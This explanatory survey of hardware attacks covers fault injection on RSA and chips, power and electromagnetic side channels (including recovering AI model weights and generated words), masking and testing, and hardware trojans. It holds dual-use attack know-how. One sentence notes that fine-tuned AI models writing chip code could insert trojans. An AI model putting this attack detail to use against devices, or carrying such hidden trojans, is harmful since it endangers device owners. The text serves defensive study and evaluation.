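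Many devices calculate the signature modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately and then combine the results with the Chinese remainder theorem (CRT), which makes signing about four times as fast. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) showed in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* that this method also makes the key extremely vulnerable to a fault.

Take a toy key with *N* = 187 = 11 × 17, *e* = 7 and *d* = 23, and sign the message 5:

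- The half modulo 11 is 4.
- The half modulo 17 is 10.
- The only number from 0 to 186 with both these remainders is 180, so the signature is 180.

Now suppose a fault flips one bit in the first half and changes 4 (binary 100) into 5 (binary 101). The device combines 5 with 10 and outputs 27. An attacker who knows the message and the public key calculates:

27⁷ mod 187 = 124

124 − 5 = 119

gcd(119, 187) = 17

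The greatest common divisor (gcd) of 124 − 5 = 119 and the modulus 11 × 17 = 187 is 17, one of the secret primes. The half of the calculation modulo 17 was right, so 124 and 5 leave the same remainder when divided by 17, and their difference is a multiple of 17. It is not a multiple of 11, because the half modulo 11 was wrong. The same method works on a full-sized key, because computers can find common divisors quickly even for numbers they can't factor.

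The attack works with any error that affects only one half of the CRT computation. The original attack also needed a correct signature of the same message. Arjen Lenstra then found the version above, which doesn't. Without the CRT shortcut, an attacker needs roughly 1,000 faulty signatures.

A proof that the code computes RSA signatures correctly remains valid even when a hardware fault corrupts a signature. The simplest defence is to check each signature before releasing it. Here the faulty signature is 27, and 27⁷ mod 187 gives 124 instead of the message, 5, so the device would withhold the result. Adding random data to the message also blocks this attack, provided the attacker can't learn the data from the faulty signature.

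### Breaking a phone chip in minutes

The Dimensity 7300 is a recent MediaTek processor used in many Android phones. The first program it runs, the boot ROM, is built into the chip. If this program finds no valid software to load, it accepts simple repair commands, including ones that read and write memory at a short list of permitted addresses.

Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the wallet maker's security team used electromagnetic pulses to get past the address check and run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level. They made about one attempt a second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts worked, so a success took 100 to 1,000 seconds on average. The work took about three months, mostly with tools that Ledger has released as open source.

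MediaTek replied that electromagnetic attacks are out of scope for a consumer chip, and that makers of products such as hardware wallets should add their own protection. VPNCentral's *MediaTek Dimensity 7300 flaw can expose Android PINs and wallet data* reports that MediaTek has since sent phone makers patches that make the attack harder. The patches cannot remove the flaw from the boot ROM.

### A microcontroller built to resist faults

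The RP2350 is a better test of defences because Raspberry Pi designed it to resist fault attacks. This small, cheap processor has secure boot, so it runs only software signed with the owner's key. It also has glitch detectors and a coprocessor that helps programs check themselves. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from a locked chip.

When nobody had succeeded after a month, Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Its *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries. Three used faults, and the fourth read the memory cells with an ion beam. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

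Aedan Cullen's entry exploited the chip's own defence against faults. The chip detects power failures by reading a known value next to each critical setting. Cullen cut the memory's power just after one of these checks, and the memory kept returning the known value. The chip then used that value as its security settings, and the value happened to switch on debugging.

Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip one instruction in the code that restarts the chip, and the chip then ran unsigned software. The code that receives the restart command was protected against faults, but it passed the request to a second routine that treated it as safe. Finding this took months, but repeating such attacks is easier. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, the blogger mkesenheimer measured a 2.5% success rate for a voltage glitch that exposed the protected memory.

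Raspberry Pi paid all four entrants in full and published the flaws. According to *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), two later revisions of the chip, A3 and A4, include fixes for all the fault attacks.

A4 resisted attack until September 2026, when Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) described how Ledger's team extracted a secret from it. They had set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity and permanently disabled debugging. The team located the debugging controls with a microscope that detects the faint light from working transistors, then switched debugging back on with laser pulses at two nearby points. The attack requires about $250,000 of equipment and cutting open the chip's package.

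### What each defence misses

Repeating a calculation and comparing the results takes extra time, but it can stop an attacker who manages only one fault. Checking an RSA signature takes little computation when *e* is small. For larger exponents, Adi Shamir proposed computing both halves with an extra random factor *r* and comparing the two results modulo *r*. About one in *r* random errors goes unnoticed, or one in four billion for a 32-bit *r*. Boneh and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the final step, where the device combines the halves.

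Redundant encodings make valid values differ in many bits. If a PIN check returns 0 for success and 1 for failure, a single flipped bit can turn failure into success. Liu and colleagues use 10101010 and 01010101 instead, so all eight bits must change to turn one into the other. This helps only if the rest of the program rejects every other value. The RP2350 stores eight copies of its permanent "debugging off" setting and determines the value by vote, but Ledger's team attacked a register that can override the setting, where changing two bits was enough.

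Sensors detect the disturbance itself and can halt the chip before the fault does harm, but they miss disturbances in parts of the chip they don't cover. The RP2350 has only four glitch detectors, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, so an electromagnetic pulse or laser can act between them. The detectors also missed some voltage glitches. Muench and colleagues found that the designers had calibrated them for the normal 150 MHz clock, while the code under attack ran on a slower one. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how well the detectors work.

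In dual-core lockstep, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. This detects most errors that affect only one core. A dip in a shared power supply can cause the same error in both, so designers often run one core a few clock cycles behind the other. Lockstep also can't detect a corrupted value that both cores read from memory. Liu and colleagues conclude that lockstep reduces fault attacks but doesn't fully prevent them.

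Defenses against software bugs may not work against induced faults. CHERI is a processor extension that attaches limits to each pointer and checks them at every memory access. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) tested it in an emulator and found that if a fault skips the check but not the access, the protection fails for that operation. An attacker often needs several such skips to reach useful data, but changing the stored limits instead can take fewer faults.

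None of these defences is enough alone, but they work well together. A sensor limits how often an attacker can try, and a repeated check requires two successful faults per attempt.

### Proofs that allow for faults

An ordinary software proof assumes that the processor executes every instruction correctly. A proof can instead include a fault model, which specifies what kinds of fault can happen and how many. At each step, the modelled machine either executes the next instruction or, if it has used up fewer than *k* faults, skips it. The theorem then has this form:

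*If faults skip at most k instructions, then property P holds.*

An ordinary proof is the case *k* = 0, with no faults. Consider a program that compares a password and jumps to a refusal if the password is wrong. A fault that skips the jump lets the attacker in, so the theorem is false for *k* = 1. If the program makes this check twice, one skip still leaves a working check, so the theorem is true for *k* = 1 but false for *k* = 2, because two skips can bypass both.

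Resistance to *k* faults is harder to prove as *k* grows. A run of 1,000 instructions has 1,000 possible single skips, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so tools have to analyze many cases together.

Such proofs have corrected mistaken beliefs about RSA defences. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014) found many attacks on a version of CRT-RSA protected by Shamir's method. A more elaborate version by Aumüller and colleagues resisted any one fault, but it resisted two faults only if the attacker was weaker than the proof's own model allowed. In *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant’s Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack*, Rauzy and Guilley (2014) showed that Vigilant's defence was broken, though less badly than earlier critics had thought.

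If an attacker induces more than *k* faults, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the device. Needing more faults does slow the attack. If each skip works 1% of the time, independently, with one attempt a second, a single skip takes 100 seconds on average and a double skip takes 10,000, or nearly three hours. That might deter a thief in a hurry, but not someone who owns the device. The real difference may also be smaller, since Hextree's attack on the RP2350 needed two faults and worked fairly reliably.

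The kind of fault matters as much as the number. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) gives an example of a program that is safe whichever of two branches it takes. An analysis that considers only faults that reverse the choice finds no problem. But a fault can also skip the jump at the end of the first branch, so the program runs both branches and violates the property it was meant to guarantee.

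A model can also be too broad. Liu and colleagues found that tools that allow any bit to flip mark nearly every line as vulnerable, which gives a programmer little idea of what to fix. A model also has to describe the machine code, because the compiler can undo a defence. Muench's attack on the RP2350 depended on how the compiler had ordered a few instructions.

Even a careful model can leave out some of what a real chip does. Ledger's team were trying to make the MediaTek processor skip the check on a read command when a fault made it send out its entire boot memory.

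### How a laboratory tests a chip

A laboratory usually starts with more help than an attacker has, which may include the source code and a signal that marks the start of the operation under test. The laboratory connects the chip to equipment that can disturb it at a chosen moment, restart it and record its response.

For a voltage test, the evaluator varies the strength, timing and length of the glitch. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the responses into normal operation, a crash or reset, a fault of no use to an attacker, the intended fault, and a missing start signal. Crashes are informative because useful faults tend to occur at settings between those that do nothing and those that crash the chip.

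An attacker can stop at one reliable setting, but an evaluator should map the whole range of settings that cause harmful faults, so that the designer knows what a defence has to cover. These aims call for different searches. One of GlitchLab's two automated methods reproduced the target fault 7 to 21 times as often, while the other found 30% more of the settings that caused faults in an encryption program.

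Whether a chip appears to pass can also depend on the search method. On a password check, two established methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts, while two new methods succeeded on the same hardware.

As with the graphics cards that showed no bit flips, a clean result only sets an upper limit. If 5,000 random attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.06%

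at 95% confidence. At one attempt a second, an attack with that success rate would take about 28 minutes on average. The limit also applies only to the range of settings that the laboratory tried.

### What a pass certifies

Accredited laboratories evaluate secure elements, the hardened chips in payment cards and some phones. Many do so under the Common Criteria, an international standard. They score each attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it requires. A chip passes if the laboratory finds no attack that scores below the required level. The result applies only to the version tested, used as the manufacturer instructs, and to attack methods known at the time.

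A pass is still useful because the laboratory has tried attacks that the buyer could not, and a chip that can be broken only with $250,000 of equipment is safe from most thieves. But an assessor should check which attacks the evaluation covered. Hériveaux (2020), in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, pointed out that the ATECC508A, a chip that guarded private keys in a bitcoin wallet, had voltage sensors and a metal shield but no protection against lasers.

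A missed weakness usually becomes known when another team publishes an attack, often years after the chip went on sale. The manufacturer then has to decide whether to change the circuit, but devices already sold keep the old one. *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (2021) reports that the circuit in the ATECC508A's successor looked identical to the original under a microscope, and that several laser faults together were enough to defeat it.

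Devices in use give less warning. The RP2350 records when a glitch detector caused its last reset, so an owner could log these events and investigate a sudden run of them. But the owner of a stolen device won't see its log, and a fault that the detectors miss leaves no record.

The assessor should find out what an attacker gains by breaking one device. If every unit has its own key, an attacker who spends $250,000 on a laser laboratory still has to prepare and attack each chip separately. But if all the units share a key, extracting it from one chip compromises the rest, even if the attack destroys that chip.

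## Measuring leakage through power use and electromagnetic emission

An attacker can learn a secret by measuring the power a chip draws, or the electromagnetic field around it, while the chip handles that secret. Unlike a fault attack, this does not disturb the chip. The chip still computes every result correctly, so a proof of the software remains valid and repeating the calculation does not expose the attack.

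### Why power use depends on data

A processor represents bits as voltages. To change a wire from 0 to 1, a transistor lets in enough current to charge it, and another transistor drains the charge when the wire changes back. A wire that keeps its value needs very little current. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, in *PLATYPUS*, a study of power attacks on Intel processors, give the power a chip spends on switching as

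*P* = α × *C* × *V*² × *F*

Here *C* is the capacitance the chip has to charge, *V* the supply voltage, *F* the clock frequency and α the probability that a wire switches, which depends on the data.

Suppose a register holds 00001111. Overwriting it with 00001100 flips two bits, while overwriting it with 11110000 flips all eight and draws more current. Engineers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance and the number of 1s in a value its Hamming weight. Both affect power use on real processors.

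Changes in current also change the magnetic field around the wires, so a small coil held near the chip picks up similar information. The coil can single out one part of the chip, whereas a probe on the power supply measures the current for all of it.

### Recovering a key from noisy measurements

Some programs run different instructions when a key bit is 1 than when it is 0, and the difference may be visible in a single recording, called a trace. More often the signal is much smaller than the noise from the rest of the chip, and the attacker has to average many traces.

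If the noise in one measurement has size σ, the noise in an average of *n* measurements is σ/√*n*. For a signal one tenth the size of the noise to stand three standard errors clear of zero,

0.1σ = 3σ/√*n*, so √*n* = 30 and *n* = 900.

Detecting a signal half as large takes four times as many measurements, 3,600 instead of 900. For the original signal, an attacker who compares the averages of two groups needs 1,800 measurements in each group, because both averages contain noise.

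Correlation power analysis guesses an AES key one byte at a time. A common AES key has 128 bits, far too many to guess at once, but AES begins by combining each key byte with one message byte and looking up the result in a fixed table. The attacker records the power used while encrypting many known messages, then tries all 256 possible values of a single key byte. For each guess, they work out which table value every message would produce, count its 1s, and check whether the measured power rises and falls with that count. The right guess should match best. Covering all sixteen bytes takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

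Constant-time code doesn't prevent it, because the key's bits still pass through registers and wires.

### Reading power through software

Processors measure or estimate their own power use to avoid overheating, and software can read the result. Until 2020, Linux let any program read these figures on Intel processors. Lipp and colleagues found that one of them updated every 50 microseconds, 20 times as often as Intel's documentation indicated. They recovered AES keys from the Linux kernel and from an SGX enclave using only a program on the same machine. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions.

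An attacker who controls the operating system can make an enclave repeat one instruction as often as they like and measure its energy use each time. Lipp and colleagues extracted an RSA key from an enclave this way within 100 minutes. Linux has since restricted energy readings to privileged users. Intel also released microcode that makes the readings less dependent on the data being processed when SGX is on.

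Blocking access to power readings does not fully stop the leak. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues exploited the way a busy processor lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. Processing data that draws more power can therefore slow a program, and an attacker can detect the slowdown over a network by timing the program's replies. In one test, a processor alternated between 4.4 and 4.3 GHz and spent more time at the lower speed when its data contained more 1s. A task of 4.4 billion cycles takes 1 second at the higher speed and 1.023 seconds at the lower one.

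Wang and colleagues used this to extract keys from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption method, in 36 and 89 hours. They sent specially prepared messages that made the calculation get stuck at zero depending on one bit of the key, so that bit affected thousands of operations. According to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022), the fixes slowed Cloudflare's version by 5% and Microsoft's by 11%. The attack depended on this amplification, so it does not show that every constant-time program leaks enough information to be usable over a network.

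### Screens and cables

Governments have known since the Second World War that equipment gives off readable signals. TEMPEST, originally an American code name, now refers both to this kind of eavesdropping and to the standards for preventing it.

A display cable sends the pixels of an image in a fixed order and acts as a weak antenna. An eavesdropper who matches the timing can rebuild the picture. The cable repeats the image, typically 60 times a second, so a page that stays on the screen for 15 seconds gives the eavesdropper 900 copies to average. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck reported that a television set with a suitable antenna could pick up and display the contents of some screens from hundreds of metres away. The attack reveals only what the screen shows, so it can expose a document but not a key that stays inside the processor.

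| Method | Distance | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip | Millimetres | Possession of the device, often with its case open |
| Software power readings (PLATYPUS) | Any | A program running on the machine |
| Timing changes in clock speed (Hertzbleed) | Any | Permission to send it requests |
| Screens and cables (TEMPEST) | Up to hundreds of metres for old screens | A place to put an antenna |

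### EUCLEAK and the certified chip

A YubiKey is a small device that proves its owner's identity when they log in to a website. It stores its keys in a secure element made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of such chips. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a key from one of these secure elements by measuring its electromagnetic field.

The device signs a challenge from the website using ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature it picks a new secret number *k*, derives a public number *r* from it, and computes

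*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the long-term key and *h* is a fingerprint of the message. Everyone can see *r*, *s*, *h* and *N*. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*. In a toy example with *N* = 23, *r* = 4, *s* = 20 and *h* = 3, an attacker who learns that *k* = 5 calculates *ks* − *h* = 97, which leaves 5 when divided by 23. The inverse of 4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 1. The key is therefore 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves 7.

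Infineon's software computed *k*⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depended on the numbers involved. Roche could see the differences in duration in the traces. Infineon had tried to protect *k* by first multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but the random number was too short. Roche recovered the product and then searched for the random number. There are about four billion 32-bit numbers, and a known shortcut finds the right one in about 65,000 steps, roughly the square root of that total.

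The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 more for the YubiKey measurements, but expects the cheaper one would have been enough. Recording 200 signatures took about five minutes. Six of the traces were suitable for the analysis, and five of those revealed the key. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly manual work that Roche thinks a program could do in under an hour.

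An attacker would have to open the YubiKey's plastic case and return the device without the owner noticing, and Roche did not work out how to reseal the case. The attacker may also need the victim's password. Each website has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the measurements for every account. Roche advises owners to keep using affected devices because they still protect against phishing, which is a much more common danger.

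The attack affects all YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a hardware security module, with firmware older than 2.4.0. Roche found the same flaw in two newer Infineon product lines, including the TPM chips that help computers start securely, and suspects it in every Infineon security chip that uses the company's cryptographic library. Some electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets use that library, but Roche did not test any.

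Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024, but owners cannot update the firmware of a YubiKey they already have. Infineon wrote a patch that makes the random number as long as *k*. For a 256-bit *k*, the shortcut would then take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A website can also limit the damage by checking the counter that the device sends with each login, since a copied device and the original will eventually send conflicting counts.

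The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, most of them at the highest level for resistance to attack. Roche notes that one laboratory, TÜVIT, carried out all of them. A buyer should therefore not count them as 80 independent attempts to find the flaw.

### Recovering AI models and their output

AI chips leak as well. The 2025 attack *BarraCUDA* recovered a neural network's weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that the attack required about 15 million traces over ten days.

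In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) needed only a few hundred thousand traces on a newer Jetson. A graphics chip multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, so they predicted the combined power of all those multiplications instead of one. Using several moments from each trace reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight. They chose inputs that isolated one weight at a time and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network.

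Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model with about a billion weights. After two million traces, and assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights, they ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The right value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say the long-range attack is not yet practical.

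The layout of a model's layers is easier to recover than its weights. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe ModelSpy, which reconstructs the layout from a graphics card's emissions, even through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports a range of up to six metres, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports an accuracy of up to 97.6%. The layout doesn't give an attacker a working copy of the model, but it helps them design inputs that fool the model.

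In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered words that a language model generated on a Raspberry Pi 5. With a probe under the board, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had generated with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. For words they had not trained the attack on, the right one was among the top 100 of 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. They made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the model give two-word answers with the sensitive word always second. Still, many people run a model on their own device to keep their questions private, and this does not protect them from someone who can put a probe on the device.

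### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking splits a secret into random parts called shares. To split a bit *a* in two, the chip picks a random bit *a*₁ and computes *a*₂ = *a* ⊕ *a*₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share alone is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever *a* is. The chip then calculates with the shares and combines them only when it needs the final result.

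In *Private Circuits*, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003) showed how to turn any circuit into a larger one that computes the same results but provably reveals nothing to an attacker who can read any *t* wires in each clock cycle. Under this probing model, the designer needs to know how much information can leak but not how it leaks.

Their construction uses 2*t* + 1 shares. A NOT gate only has to flip one share, which flips the secret. An AND gate has to multiply every share of one input by every share of the other. That takes 9 products with three shares and 25 with five, so the size of the circuit grows with the square of *t*.

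The attacker's work grows much faster. Write each share as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, so that multiplying the shares gives the secret. Suppose each measurement contains a share at one tenth the size of the noise. An attacker facing *d* shares can measure each one and multiply the results, but the signal in the product is only 0.1ᵈ times the size of the noise. By the same reasoning as before,

*n* = 9 ÷ 0.1²ᵈ = 9 × 100ᵈ.

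Each extra share therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 100. The times below use the rate in Roche's YubiKey test, 40 signatures a minute:

| Shares | Products per AND gate | Measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 1 | 900 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 90,000 | 38 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 9 million | 156 days |
| 4 | 16 | 900 million | 43 years |

This growth depends on noise. If an attacker can read each share clearly in a single trace, they can combine the shares, and adding more makes little difference. Lipp and colleagues conclude that masking is not enough for an SGX enclave when the attacker can repeat one instruction indefinitely. The shares stay the same during the repeats, so averaging the measurements removes the noise that masking relies on.

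### How a chip can recombine the shares

The proof assumes that each wire carries one value per clock cycle and that reading one wire reveals only that value. On a real chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch several times before it settles, producing brief wrong values called glitches.

Take an AND gate with two shares for each input. One of its wires should carry

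(*r* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁

where *r* is a new random bit that hides the rest. Suppose *r* arrives late and its wire still carries 0. For a moment, the output is *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁. If the secret *b* is 0, its two shares are equal, and half the time both are 1. The output is then *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂, which is the secret *a*. An attacker who measures that wire's power learns about *a* from a single probe, although the ideal circuit would have revealed nothing.

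Coupling can have the same effect without a glitch. Two neighbouring wires take more energy to switch in opposite directions than in the same direction. If they carry the two shares of a secret, the energy depends on whether the shares match, and therefore on the secret. A similar leak occurs when software overwrites one share with the other in the same register. The number of bits that flip is the Hamming weight of the secret, *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂.

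In all these cases, the chip does not meet the theorem's conditions. Designers can add registers that hold back signals until they settle, clear a register before reusing it, and keep shares apart on the chip. A stricter proof can allow for glitches by assuming that a probe on a wire reveals every input to the logic between the last register and that wire. Coupling depends on the physical layout, so engineers also have to measure the finished chip.

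### Comparing the cost of defences

Adding noise is simpler than masking but less efficient when the attacker can collect many traces. With ten times as much noise, the attacker needs 100 times as many traces, about the same gain as going from one share to two. Matching three shares would take 100 times as much noise, and generating it uses power.

Shielding requires no change to the software. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop their long-range attack, but not an attacker who has the device and can remove the metal. Ishai and colleagues add that such a defence works only against the channels its designer thought of.

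Key rotation limits how many measurements an attacker can make of any one key. If an attack needs 9 million measurements, changing the key after every 100,000 uses should stop it. The owner has to distribute new keys and cancel old ones, which is easy for a server but hard for a passport. Rotation would have done little against EUCLEAK, where one suitable trace could reveal the key.

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
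|---|---|---|
| Masking | Circuit size or running time, growing with the square of the number of shares; random bits | Glitches, coupling and measurements with little noise |
| Added noise | Power and chip area | Attackers who can average more traces |
| Shielding | Metal, space and sometimes cooling | Attackers who can open the device |
| Key rotation | Managing and replacing keys | Attacks that need only a few traces |

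Masking is usually the best choice for a chip that an attacker may own, provided the leakage is noisy enough. Coron and Spignoli's *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* describes an alternative whose running time grows only linearly with the number of probes it resists, but for AES it outperforms masking only from about 6,000 probes.

### Testing a chip for leakage

The usual leakage test, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), doesn't try to recover a key. The evaluator records the chip many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then compares the two groups at every moment in the trace:

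*t* = (difference between the averages) ÷ √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure the spread within each group, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of traces. This *t* is a test statistic, not the number of probes. If it goes above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment, the chip fails the test.

The threshold is 4.5 standard errors rather than three because a trace contains so many samples. Alhalawani and colleagues' traces had about 11 million each. If nothing leaked and the samples were independent, about 30,000 would exceed a threshold of 3 by chance, and about 76 would exceed 4.5. For long traces, an evaluator should therefore use a higher threshold or repeat the test and check whether the same samples exceed the threshold again.

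A chip that leaks can also pass. Suppose its signal is one hundredth the size of the noise and the evaluator records 100,000 traces per group. The expected value of *t* is 0.01 ÷ √(2/100,000) ≈ 2.2, so the chip will probably pass. An attacker with a million traces per group would expect a *t* of about 7.1.

The standard test also compares the groups at one moment at a time. In a correctly masked chip with two shares, neither share differs on average between the groups, so the test detects no leakage. An attacker can still recover the secret by combining measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share. Evaluators can test pairs of moments too, but a trace with 10,000 samples has about 50 million pairs.

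A pass also covers only the operation, inputs and probe position that the evaluator tried. Roche searched Infineon's main signature calculation without success before finding the leak in the inversion step near the end. A test that recorded only the main calculation would have missed the leak.

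## Looking for hardware altered in design, manufacture or shipping

Leakage and fault tests examine a chip's ordinary behaviour, so they don't help much against a hardware trojan that stays inactive until an attacker activates it, or against an implant added to the equipment after the chips are made.

### From circuit description to delivery

A chip's designers write part of the code that describes its circuits and license the rest as ready-made blocks, such as a memory controller. Software tools turn the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A back-end team, often at another company, then decides where each gate and wire goes and produces a layout, a set of shapes for each layer of the chip. A mask shop turns the shapes into stencils, which a foundry uses to print the layers on silicon. Other companies package the chips, solder them to boards and ship the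 products.

Most chip companies use someone else's foundry because building their own would be so expensive. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

| Stage | Who could alter the product | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | An employee or contractor | How the circuit works and how colleagues will test it |
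| Licensed blocks | The block's vendor | How customers will connect the block |
| Design tools | The toolmaker, or someone who tampers with the tool | How to recognise a useful target in a stranger's design |
| Layout | The back-end company | Which wires matter, which the netlist's names make easy |
| Masks and fabrication | Mask shop or foundry staff | What the shapes do, and where there is room for a change |
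| Packaging | Packaging staff | How to substitute a chip that passes the final tests |
| Board assembly | The assembly plant or a parts supplier | Which connections carry firmware or commands |
| Delivery | A distributor, a courier or an intelligence agency | Who the buyer is and which model they ordered |

An attacker at the foundry has one of the hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that standard software can turn a layout back into a netlist, but the netlist lacks the names that show what each register is for. To work that out, the attacker would have to simulate programs and watch which bits change.

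The stage at which hardware is altered also determines who receives it. A change to the design ends up in every chip sold, possibly including those the attacker's own government buys, whereas someone who intercepts a parcel can choose a single victim.

Design tools now include AI models that write circuit code. *RTLGuard* (2026) warns that chip companies may rely on small models that outsiders have fine-tuned and whose training history nobody can verify. Such a model could insert a trojan into code that the designers think of as their own.

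### Trigger and payload

A trojan usually has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes a processor trojan that other researchers built in 2008. A particular network message triggered it, and its payload gave the sender complete control of the machine. Other payloads leak a key, give wrong results or shut the chip down.

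A good trigger is very unlikely to go off during testing. If it waits for 64 particular bits, a tester who tries a billion random inputs a second would need about

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 585 years,

to hit it. But a more elaborate trigger needs more gates, which take up space and draw power, so it is easier to find by inspecting the chip.

*SenTrojan* (2026) describes sensor trojans triggered by a specially made physical signal from outside, rather than a digital one. A verified controller connected to such a sensor would work correctly, but on a false reading.

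### Making random numbers guessable

Encryption keys start as random numbers. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed how a foundry could make these numbers guessable without adding any wires or transistors.

Transistors depend on small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which give each region of the silicon a positive or negative polarity. If a foundry swaps the polarity in part of a gate, the gate's output can stay at 0 or 1 whatever its input. The wiring layers, which inspectors photograph, look the same. Companies already sell a similar technique for hiding a circuit's function from competitors.

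The team applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator stores two secret 128-bit values, *K* and *c*, and produces each random number by encrypting *c* with AES, using *K* as the key. The trojan fixes all 128 bits of *K* and 96 bits of *c* at values the attacker chose, leaving 32 bits of *c* unknown. Each fixed bit requires changes to 4 of the 32 transistors in a flip-flop, so the trojan alters 224 × 4 = 896 transistors in a processor that has more than a billion.

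Suppose a program uses one of these numbers as a key. The attacker can try every possible value of the 32 unknown bits. At a billion guesses a second, this takes

2³² ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 4.3 seconds.

With a generator that works properly, the attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion keys per second, that would take about 10²² years.

The output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed bits, because AES thoroughly scrambles even very similar inputs. It passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute. The generator also tests itself whenever the chip powers up, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. An attacker can pass this test by simulating different fixed bits until some give the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries. The self-test was the only check on the finished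 generator, because Intel had left out the usual test connections to prevent their misuse.

The team used layouts and simulations but did not manufacture a chip. The NIST tests also missed a weakness in the 32-bit version. It can produce only 2³² different numbers, so after about 77,000 of them, or 1.2 MB of output, two will probably be identical. A properly working generator would almost never repeat a 128-bit number. If the attacker left 64 bits unknown instead, a buyer would need about 81 GB of output to find a repeat. But the attacker would then need up to 585 years to guess a key at the same speed, or seven months with a thousand times the computing power.

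A proof about encryption software normally assumes that the keys are random, so it gives no protection against altered hardware that makes them predictable. Software can reduce the risk by mixing in randomness from other sources, as Linux does.

Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in an AES circuit designed to resist power analysis. The gates still gave the right outputs but drew extra power for certain data. In simulation, someone who knew this pattern could recover the key, while the common power attacks worked no better than on the original circuit. An evaluator who tried only those attacks would have missed the alteration.

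### A trojan in a manufactured processor

Dopant changes can only modify existing gates, which makes it hard to build a complicated trigger. For A2, Yang and colleagues instead added a small circuit to the OR1200, an open-source processor, and had the chip manufactured.

The trigger is a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a chosen wire changes value. The charge leaks away, so occasional changes have no effect, but many in quick succession fill the capacitor. Suppose each change closes a tenth of the gap between the capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, the capacitor's share of the supply voltage after *n* changes is

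1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which passes one half at the seventh change. The smaller of the two triggers on the real chips needed about seven changes at 120 million a second, and about twelve at 11 million a second, because more charge leaked away between changes.

The payload is a gate attached to the bit that records whether the processor is running the kernel or an ordinary program. Once the capacitor holds enough charge, the gate switches this bit to kernel mode. In one version, the chosen wire changes when a program divides by zero, which normal software rarely does but an attacker's program can do repeatedly. Once the bit switches, that program has full control of the machine. A verified kernel could not prevent this, because its proof assumes that the processor changes modes only as the ISA allows.

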